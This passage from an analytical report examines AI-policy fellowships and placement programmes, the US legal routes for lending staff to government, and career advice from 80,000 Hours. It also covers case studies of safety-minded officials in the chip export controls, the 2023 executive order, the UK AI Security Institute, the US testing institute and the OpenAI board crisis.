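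The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 class. Nobody knows how many were strong candidates, but so many applicants make it harder to assume that a post in AI policy would otherwise go to someone with no interest in the subject. In the earlier worked model, placement was the better option under that assumption but the worse one if the post would otherwise go to a capable specialist.

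GovAI's summer fellowship in Washington is a research post. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) introduces 16 fellows, who spent June to August on supervised AI governance projects. Like the Federation's scheme, the fellowship may lead to a government job later, but it is closer to field-building than to placement.

In 2025 the UK government announced an Open-Source AI Fellowship, which is funded in much the same way as Horizon's but has a quite different purpose. It places engineers in the Incubator for AI, a unit in the technology department, and Meta pays for it through a grant to the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows use open-source models to build tools for civil servants, and ministers hope this will save money. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of such models, so it stood to gain if governments came to rely on them. Supporters of safety fellowships can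 cite this case when they argue that companies will place their own people anyway.

The American programmes are also linked by funding. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants that Horizon has made, including $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to the AAAS.

### The legal routes

Outside organisations usually lend staff to US agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains that an agency may take on a person from a university, a non-profit, or a state or local government for up to two years without the normal hiring process. The agency head can extend this by up to two more years. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences has made agreements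 of each kind. According to the Department of Energy's *An Introduction to Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments*, the work must concern both the agency and the lending organisation and should serve a sound public purpose.

Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, a non-profit may lend staff only if one of its principal functions is to offer services such as professional advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A think tank can probably meet that test, and an organisation that trains people for government perhaps can too. A foundation that only makes grants would have more trouble.

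U.S. Code's *Assignments of employees from State or local governments* allows an agency to take a borrowed person either through a temporary appointment, outside the competitive process, or on "detail", in which the person remains the lender's employee. These rules are written for state and local employees, but a clause in OpenJurist's *Assignments to and from States* extends them to staff of universities and other eligible organisations.

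The agency has to pay someone on detail only if their outside salary is lower than the job's normal pay. According to OpenJurist's *5 USC 3374*, the person still counts as an agency employee under the federal rules on conduct and the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. A fellow on detail can therefore draw a salary from a non-profit while being bound by the same conduct and ethics rules as a civil servant.

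The text of the IPA does not support suggestions in some press reports that it also lets non-profits pay for fellows in congressional offices. Its definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not mention members' offices or committees. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not very similar to the bodies listed.

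Congress has its own rules for fellows. The House Ethics Committee allows an office to accept a fellow from a mid-career education programme while the fellow's employer keeps paying them. An organisation with no tie to the office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members and their staff may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices.

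According to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, a Senate fellow's supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. The group found no such requirement in the House. House fellows may not work on anything that benefits their sponsor, but the group argued that nobody can enforce this rule properly without knowing who the sponsors are and what they pay.

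That ban would be hard to apply to an AI fellow, even with full disclosure. A company's fellow who drafts a tax break for the company clearly violates the ban. But Horizon sells nothing and takes no position on bills, so it would not obviously benefit from a law on testing AI models, even if some of its donors would like the law to pass.

An agency can also hire people itself. According to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us*, the General Services Administration employs each fellow at GS-15, the highest grade on the general federal pay scale, and sends them to another agency for a year, with a possible second. The government pays the fellows, which removes one of the main complaints about placement. Agencies can also hire fellows under an authority called Schedule A(r). A guide from the Federation of American Scientists (2023) suggests that managers underuse such routes because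 they struggle to find out how the routes work. Ordinary hiring is opaque, and applicants may wait months for a reply.

Fellowships cannot give people political appointments, because the White House chooses its appointees, almost always from the president's party, and the Senate has to confirm the most senior. A placement organisation can make somebody better qualified and better known, and think tanks sometimes do this unintentionally. 80,000 Hours describes junior researchers who got an appointment by following a senior colleague into a new administration.

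### What 80,000 Hours tells applicants

Most people who want to work on AI policy will not get a fellowship, and many of them turn to 80,000 Hours. Its advice from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about what to do first. 80,000 Hours tells beginners in its guide to the policy landscape not to wait for a job about AI. An intern in Congress will spend much of the day answering the phone, but will also learn how Congress works and meet people who may be useful contacts later.

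But it advises anyone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years to focus on AI sooner, take a short master's degree instead of a law degree or doctorate, and apply for fellowships or jobs as congressional staff. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful. Kao and Ji's study of House aides gives this view some support, since aides' contributions to legislation did not clearly grow with experience.

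Its rules of thumb for Congress are that a Senate office usually matters more than a House office, a committee more than a member's personal office, and the majority party more than the minority. Committee jobs are harder to get, so people often start with a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. A strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years.

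By contrast, 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post usually takes too long. It makes an exception for people who are already senior or have a lot of outside experience. Someone who followed this advice would give up a career official's job security to gain influence sooner.

Anyone who wants to work in Congress has to choose a party early, and switching later is rare. Even a small donation or membership in a partisan student group can close off jobs with the other party. Individuals can make this choice for themselves, but a programme that places dozens of people has to consider the combined effect of their choices.

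80,000 Hours now gives state governments more attention than it did in its earlier advice. States move faster than Congress, their jobs attract fewer applicants, and they often have so little technical expertise that one capable person can make a large difference. 80,000 Hours recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and protects whistleblowers at AI companies. New York's RAISE Act followed within months. Horizon's fellowship places people in Washington, DC, so it does little for anyone who takes this advice. The risk of working on state policy is that Congress can override state laws, as the Senate's draft AI bill would do.

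80,000 Hours also warns that work in government carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other careers in AI governance. People in office can tie AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for the other to dismiss. They can give the false impression that the risks are under control, or hold back technology that would do a lot of good. Bad laws are also much harder to undo than bad think-tank reports.

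Its example of well-meant legislation that missed its target comes from the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mostly dealt with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. An official who had worked on both laws could have counted them as successes even though deaths kept rising until 2022.

The advice on military work is not entirely consistent. The landscape guide names the Defense Department among the especially promising places to work, but the career review says there is significant potential for harm there and that 80,000 Hours has not recommended many of its jobs.

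### Counting the fellows

Horizon and its supporters have published several totals that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2022 | Fellows in Open Philanthropy's first class |
| 50+ | Undated | Fellows placed up to that point |
| 85+ | Summer 2025 | The "colleagues and alumni" whom new fellows would join |
| More than 80 | Early 2026 | Fellows who had received full-time placements since 2022 |
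| 45 | Early 2026 | People in the second round of the Career Accelerator |
| 100+ | Summer 2026 | Other fellows and alumni whom new fellows would join |
| 150+ | Undated | People helped by all of Horizon's programmes |

The totals for fellows rise because Horizon adds a class each year. The figure of 50+ is older and comes from *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge's evaluation for donors. The figure of more than 80 comes from a Horizon job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. It is slightly lower than the 85+ given some months before, probably because the 85+ described a community, which could include people Horizon had chosen but not yet placed.

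The total of 150+ also includes people who were never fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's career accelerator started in April 2025, took 45 people in its second round and had approved 15 career grants, according to another advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. Horizon wanted to expand it to between 100 and 150 people a year. At that rate, the total for all programmes would soon be a poor measure of how many people have worked in government.

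The number of fellows also doesn't show how many have worked in government. Two thirds of the first class went to think tanks, and junior fellows can only be placed there. The number who have ever held a government post through Horizon must be well below 100, and Horizon would help both its supporters and its critics by publishing that figure each year.

Founders Pledge reported that Horizon had placed 100% of its fellows, and the call for the 2027 class gives a rate of "nearly 100%". These rates cover only people whom Horizon had already selected. A programme that chooses candidates whom hosts will like, trains them and then pays their salaries can be expected to place almost all of them. A high rate shows that offices will accept free skilled help, but not that they would have paid for it.

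Founders Pledge also found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon now puts the share who moved into full-time policy or government jobs at over 90%. Some decline was likely as more people finished. "Policy" includes think tanks, so a fellow who spends a year at one think tank and then joins another counts as a success. Horizon also doesn't say how long fellows stayed in these jobs, so the figure might include somebody who left for a technology company after six months.

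Founders Pledge based its evaluation on interviews with several current and former fellows and with other people in Washington policy. All the fellows said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Their answers may be accurate, but they had reason to be generous to the organisation that had launched their careers. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

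Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses US tax filings to count $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of it. Most of the rest came through charities such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings do not show who decided to give it. Dividing the total by 80 fellows gives about $376,000 each, which probably overstates the spending per fellow because Horizon ran other programmes and may not have spent all the money. Salary and stipends alone come to $150,000 a year for an ordinary fellow in the 2027 class.

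### How to find out whether a fellowship works

Like the AAAS's science fellows, many of Horizon's fellows would probably have gone into policy without a fellowship. If 70% of them would have got policy jobs anyway, a retention rate of 90% means that the fellowship changed the careers of about one fellow in five. Horizon's figures are equally consistent with the fellowship having changed nearly every fellow's career.

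An evaluator could learn more by following the applicants who only just missed a place. Suppose Horizon scores everybody on the interviews and the work test. The people just above the line should be much like the people just below it, so a later difference between their careers would mostly be due to the fellowship:

**Effect on careers = share of narrow winners in policy after five years − share of narrow losers in policy after five years**

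The main difficulty is sample size. Horizon's classes have averaged about 20 people. If 90% of 20 accepted applicants and 70% of 20 rejected applicants were working in policy, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 12 points and could easily be due to luck. With 100 people in each group, the standard error would fall to 5.5 points and the same difference would be convincing. But only part of each class is close to the selection cutoff, so Horizon might need ten years of applicants to reach 100 per group. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for one class, so it should have no trouble finding people who narrowly missed.

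Horizon would also have to track its own influence on the unsuccessful applicants. Some of them will join its Career Accelerator or win a place at TechCongress, which Horizon has funded. If they do well, the fellowship will look less effective than it is, because Horizon will have helped the comparison group too. Horizon could see how much this matters by recording every programme each person joined.

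Near misses show what the fellowship did for a person, but not what the office would have done without a fellow, which is what matters for policy. Horizon probably already has the records needed to study this. Most of its fellows receive several offers, so every year some offices must want a fellow and fail to get one. An evaluator could ask those offices what they did next. They might have hired another specialist with their own money, given the work to an aide already covering four subjects, or dropped it. If most of them found another specialist, the fellowships mainly save Congress and the agencies money.

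Careers are also only a means to better decisions. To study decisions, an evaluator could pick a few in advance, such as a clause on AI testing in a bill that a fellow's office was working on, and collect each draft. Interviews with the fellow's supervisor and with opponents of the clause would help show who made each change. Outside experts could then judge whether each change was an improvement, without knowing which ones came from the fellow. Offices would refuse to share some drafts, and the evaluator could not see classified work, so the sample would lean towards open and uncontroversial decisions.

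The evaluator would have to count failures as well as successes, including bad ideas that a fellow pushed through. The evaluator would also have to count proposals that were never adopted, because the officials 80,000 Hours interviewed thought they had more often done good by stopping a policy than by starting one.

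## What safety-minded people did once in post

No evaluator has traced a clause written by a fellow through successive drafts. But journalists, historians and a Senate committee have documented some episodes in which safety-minded people held more senior posts, or advised those who did, in the Biden White House, a British testing body, its American counterpart and on the board of OpenAI. These episodes are famous, which makes them a poor guide to the typical placement, and few of the people in them came through a fellowship. However, the decisions were important enough for outsiders to find out who wanted what.

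### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Developers need thousands of these AI chips to train a leading model. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rules stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to Chinese customers.

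Several of the officials behind the controls came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He brought in Ben Buchanan, who had run CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, on loan from Georgetown. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan also moved from CSET into the administration. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) notes that Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had already written reports calling for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools going to China.

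Matheny was clearly safety-minded. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Buchanan is harder to classify. He told the Washington Examiner that throughout his career he had worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

The Commerce Department, not the CSET alumni, had the power to issue export rules, and the president settled disputes between departments. The alumni could write the strategy, choose the technical arguments and try to bring the departments together. Chhabra had the most useful post for this, as senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president.

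According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026), the NSC's technology team had set out its approach by the summer of 2021 in an internal paper, which the heads of the main security departments approved. The team had a first plan for the controls by late 2021, and senior officials then argued about it for months.

The team believed that more computing power would keep producing much more capable AI, so even a small early restriction would have a large effect later. The team also concluded that the old policy of keeping China two generations behind in chips no longer worked. A company that cannot buy 1,000 of the best chips can get the same total computing power from 2,000 chips that are half as fast, if it can connect them and pay for the extra electricity. The administration therefore aimed for the largest lead it could get.

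Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, disagreed. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought the United States would have more leverage if Chinese companies kept depending on American technology. They also thought cutting those companies off would give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, held a similar view, and chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan. Biden, the Pentagon, and the State and Energy departments sided with the NSC.

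According to The Wire China, Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, when Matheny was still in the White House. Matheny had left by the time they came out. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". This closely fits Kingdon's account of a policy window, because the solution had been ready for most of a year when the opportunity came.

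Many other people had wanted similar controls. The first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology and pressed the Netherlands not to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington block sales of foreign-made goods if American technology was used to make them. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress recommended export controls on China. The Wire China reports that Biden's incoming staff had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment before he took office.

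Biden would therefore probably have restricted chipmaking equipment without anyone from CSET. The newcomers more clearly affected the policy's scope. They extended the plan to cover AI chips as well as equipment, and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from filling the gap. With Treasury and Commerce both doubtful, a team with less technical knowledge or conviction might have settled for a later or narrower rule, though nobody can say how much narrower.

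Dividing the credit among individuals is harder still. Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect of the policy, and the news site Semafor described Buchanan the same way. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, also called Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser and Chhabra's superior, a key architect. Sullivan could have stopped the plan at any point but backed it.

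### What is left of the controls

The 2022 controls remain in force, in a changed form, but critics and supporters both sometimes confuse them with a later rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, and it formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Washington Examiner describes Buchanan's part in restricting chip exports to China and then says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", so readers could easily conclude that the 2022 controls had been removed.

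In August 2025 the Trump administration loosened export controls on AI chips by agreeing to let Nvidia and AMD sell China some weaker ones in return for 15% of the revenue. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

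The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a regulation. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but they now judge applications for chips up to roughly the H200's level case by case. The limit is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rules put a chip in the most restricted class. For each chip, a company may ship China no more than half the number it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips first.

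In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also continues to apply the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide, which was one of the main legal tools in the 2022 controls.

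The policy has outlasted the people and the office that produced it. The Trump administration closed the NSC's technology directorate in 2025, and the Commerce Department's export bureau lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Chris McGuire, who had worked with Chhabra on the original controls, was by then at a think tank, commenting on the new rule.

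It is unclear whether the controls have made AI safer. Officials mainly justified them as a way to slow China's military, and Treasury's warning that they would spur Chinese chipmaking remains a concern. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open models, both Chinese, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models had been six to ten months. The controls may have kept the gap from closing altogether, but they have not widened it on this measure. People who fear an uncontrolled race can argue for or against the controls, because a smaller Chinese share of computing power may give American companies room to slow down, while open technological rivalry may make any agreement to slow down less likely.

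### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to a major executive action due within days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The executive action was President Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests.

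The most detailed public account of RAND's role comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter demanding that RAND explain itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he relied largely on Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on reporting and testing. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee the month before.

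That overlap suggests influence but doesn't show which way it ran. The official may have given the White House the ideas, or may have known what it was planning and recommended that to the Senate. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, so the White House was already discussing the subject before RAND's October drafts. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift to RAND, to spend as Matheny chose, dated the same month as the order. An earlier grant that year makes the financial connection more than a coincidence of dates, but neither grant shows who wrote what.

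If Politico's account is right, RAND specialists gave usable text to an overstretched office that already wanted an order, which is close to the help that Hall and Deardorff say lobbyists give their allies. Buchanan, by then a White House adviser on AI, was among the officials working on the order, so former CSET colleagues were on both sides of the exchange. Placement may have made RAND's advice easier to obtain and trust, but this is an inference from their careers, since no published document shows Buchanan asking for the drafts.

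Two RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and they urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalised a regulation requiring regular reporting, so the reporting requirement ended with the order. The testing centre at NIST continued because the department could run it without Biden's instructions.

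### A testing body in Whitehall

In Britain, the safety-minded newcomers had £100 million to spend through a taskforce on AI models, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. Two months earlier, Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that AI companies were racing towards a "God-like" technology without understanding the risks.

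Hogarth reported to the prime minister and could hire people, commission research and buy computing time, but he could not compel companies to do anything. By his own account, the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. He recruited scientists from universities and from the companies whose products the taskforce would test, including Yarin Gal of Oxford and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and earlier at GovAI. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, joined later. Paul Christiano, who would soon hold a similar post in Washington, was an outside adviser to the taskforce.

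Ministers first presented the taskforce largely as a way to build up Britain's own AI capability and help the public sector adopt the technology safely. By September 2023 it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a focus on dangerous capabilities such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The change came after Hogarth's arrival, but most likely Sunak already wanted a safety body and picked a chair who would build one. Sunak had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May and had announced an international summit on AI safety before Hogarth's appointment.

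At that summit, in November 2023, Sunak launched the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Politico reported the following spring that most of the companies had still not given the institute access before release. The institute did test many models in later years.

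By late 2026 the institute had survived two changes of prime minister after Sunak's defeat and a change of governing party, though it had lost the word "safety" from its name. It is a directorate of the science and technology department, so it is part of the civil service, not an independent regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judges it "highly effective". The paper credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, producing testing tools that safety organisations elsewhere have adopted, and attracting skilled people who could earn more in industry. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

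The government has also kept funding it. In October 2026 ministers promised an extra £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). In September the government had made Leung the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to a separate AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister as the institute's directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Henry de Zoete had entered this work under a Conservative prime minister, as Sunak's adviser on AI, and was now helping to run the institute under a Labour one.

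The institute's legal position, however, has hardly changed since 2023. It still cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access is under threat. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as being on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its access depends on good relations with a few companies, which gives its staff a reason to be careful about criticising them in public. It is not known whether they have held back. Thomson described the same temptation to hold back among officials during the Vietnam War.

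### Paul Christiano at the Commerce Department

In April 2024 Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which her department had set up inside NIST after Biden's order. His technical record made him an obvious candidate. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and became a standard part of building chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team was among the first to test whether models could acquire resources or copy themselves.

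He was also one of the best-known people in AI safety, with close ties to effective altruism. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat had reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign. Its two anonymous sources said that staff feared Christiano's association with effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity, and that political leaders were rushing the appointment through without the usual consultation. NIST is a measurement laboratory, and companies accept its standards largely because they believe it is impartial, so its scientists had reason to worry about appearances even if they thought Christiano would be fair.

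The report is weak evidence of how many people objected. No mass resignation followed, and Raimondo went ahead with the appointment. Supporters could reply that NIST needed someone who knew how to test for dangerous capabilities, that nearly everyone with that experience in 2024 had worked at an AI company or a safety organisation, and that a low estimate of the risk would also have been an opinion. The staff's complaint about process is a separate issue. If a minister's office did bypass the normal procedure, it gave opponents an argument unrelated to Christiano's ability.

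Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for abilities that matter to national security. He worked under Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, who worked under Raimondo. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

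Nobody has published an account of who decided what inside the institute, so Christiano's personal effect on these tests can only be inferred. He probably influenced the methods, since they were his speciality and his responsibility. The agreements needed the companies' consent, and both companies had already publicly committed to outside testing. No release is known to have changed because of a test he ran. The institute also had little money compared with Britain's, with up to $10 million from Congress in its first year.

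As of December 2026 the centre, which has been renamed twice, still tests models under voluntary agreements, but its remit is now closer to national security. The tests of chemical, biological and cyber abilities that Christiano was hired to develop fit that remit well. This part of the work plausibly survived because officials who disliked the phrase "AI safety" still wanted to know whether a model could help an enemy.

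### The board of OpenAI

Safety-minded people in Washington and London advised governments and tested AI models. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and did so in November 2023.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation said at the time that it expected the partnership, and the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, to bring more benefit than the money. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before CSET, joined it the same year. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur whom Cruz's letter describes as an advocate of effective altruism, had been a director since 2018.

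OpenAI's non-profit board had very strong formal powers. In 2019 OpenAI had created a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit controlled it, and the directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

By the autumn of 2023 the board had shrunk to six members. On Friday 17 November four of them (Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Their statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his place as chairman and quit the company. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were no longer directors.

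#### Why the board could not make it stick

OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, and they were free to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman. Many also stood to lose money if the company fell apart, because that would end a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had told employees almost nothing about their reasons for firing Altman, so anyone who might have sided with the board had little information to support that position.

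Investors could not outvote the board, but they could decline to put in more money, and OpenAI needed a great deal of it. Several pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing.

Microsoft had the strongest position. It supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. On the Monday it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Normally, each employee who joins a threat to quit risks leaving alone and losing a salary and shares. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter.

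This also made the board's last resort, letting OpenAI collapse, worthless. Toner reportedly told the company's executives that a collapse could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same research at a company where no director had a duty to put humanity first. Everybody in the negotiation could see that destroying OpenAI would not slow AI.

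The charter gave OpenAI's board almost complete freedom to decide (an α close to 1 in the model of the village councils), but that weekend the board turned out to have far less. This weakness dated from 2019, when OpenAI accepted its first billion dollars from Microsoft and began to rely on Microsoft's computers. Karnofsky and McCauley were both directors at the time. No public record shows how they argued or voted, and without the money OpenAI might have fallen behind. Still, the episode suggests that safety-minded directors would have done better to negotiate the terms of such dependence in advance than to rely afterwards on their power to dismiss the chief executive.

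#### Was it a safety decision?

There is only weak evidence that Altman's dismissal was an attempt by effective altruists to slow AI down, though many people saw it that way. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority and because they no longer trusted Altman. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. It also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

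Toner said that year that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented facts and in some cases lied to the board. She said that he had inaccurately described the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. He had also tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a CSET paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Directors with no interest in AI safety might have dismissed a chief executive for the same reasons. Two of the four who voted to dismiss Altman had not come from Open Philanthropy's circle, and Sutskever had given the others a long memo of complaints.

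Little of what the directors wanted has lasted. As part of the settlement, Altman stayed off the new board at first and accepted the investigation, but he became a director again in March 2024. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and a committee that can halt a release on safety grounds. The attorneys general and charity law did more to secure these powers than anyone Open Philanthropy helped on to the board, and nobody has tested whether they would work better than the old ones did if the staff united against the board.

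### Post, expertise or agreement

| Case | What the post allowed | Who already agreed | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Drafting strategy and coordinating departments | Sullivan, the Pentagon, many in Congress, finally Biden | The main controls, with a higher limit for sales to China and new limits on renting chips |
| Executive order, 2023 | Nothing formal: RAND advised from outside | The White House | The testing centre, but no duty to report |
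| British taskforce | Hiring and spending | Sunak, and his successors | A larger institute that still cannot compel access |
| Christiano's appointment | Designing and running tests | Raimondo, though reportedly not all NIST staff | Voluntary testing, under a new name |
| OpenAI's board | Dismissing the chief executive | Few of the staff, investors or partners | Non-profit control, in a new legal form |

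Formal power was a bad predictor of success in these cases. OpenAI's directors had the most formal power and lost within five days, while RAND had none and reportedly wrote parts of a presidential order. Every lasting result had the support of someone more powerful than the safety-minded person. In Britain and at NIST, that supporter had also chosen the person. This pattern fits Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' work on congressional aides, and makes it hard to say that any of these appointments changed a leader's aims.

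Expertise seems to have mattered at the next stage, when a leader wanted something done but didn't know exactly what. Biden's staff wanted to limit China's chipmaking, and people who had studied the supply chain told them which products to restrict and how to reach foreign suppliers. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and Hogarth's recruits turned that into a set of tests. This reading is an inference from five episodes. If it is right, the top row of the earlier table describes these cases reasonably well, because the alternative was usually a capable official who knew little about AI. By 2026 such an official would be easier to replace with a specialist from elsewhere.

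The diffusion rule came from the same White House as the 2022 controls, used the same legal powers and had some of the same people behind it, but it fared worse. The 2022 controls had support in both parties and two years to become established, and Trump's officials have loosened and tightened them without abolishing them. The diffusion rule angered chip companies and friendly governments, and it appeared days before the administration left office. Trump's officials stopped enforcing it within four months. The different outcomes suggest that the skill of the officials behind the two policies was not the deciding factor.

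In 2022 the Treasury was the most vocal opponent of the controls inside the government. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the November 2026 rule on rented chips came from the Treasury and the NSC, over the resistance of the Commerce Department, which normally writes such rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had complained that Commerce was too slow to close loopholes. Circumstances had also changed, since Chinese companies were by then renting Nvidia chips on a large scale. But the Treasury's reversal under new leadership is still good evidence that it matters who holds a post, although no placement programme had put Bessent in office.

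## Is it self-serving? Investigations into who pays

Unlike a treasury secretary, a fellow is often paid by a non-profit rather than by taxpayers. Since 2023, reporters and a US senator have tried to find out who provides that money and what the donors get in return.

The accusations often combine three charges that need different evidence. The first is that a donor who owns part of an AI company funds people in government, who then make the company more valuable. The second is that a funder tells people in office what to do. The third and mildest is that funders choose people who already agree with them, so they never need to give orders.

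### The reports of 2023

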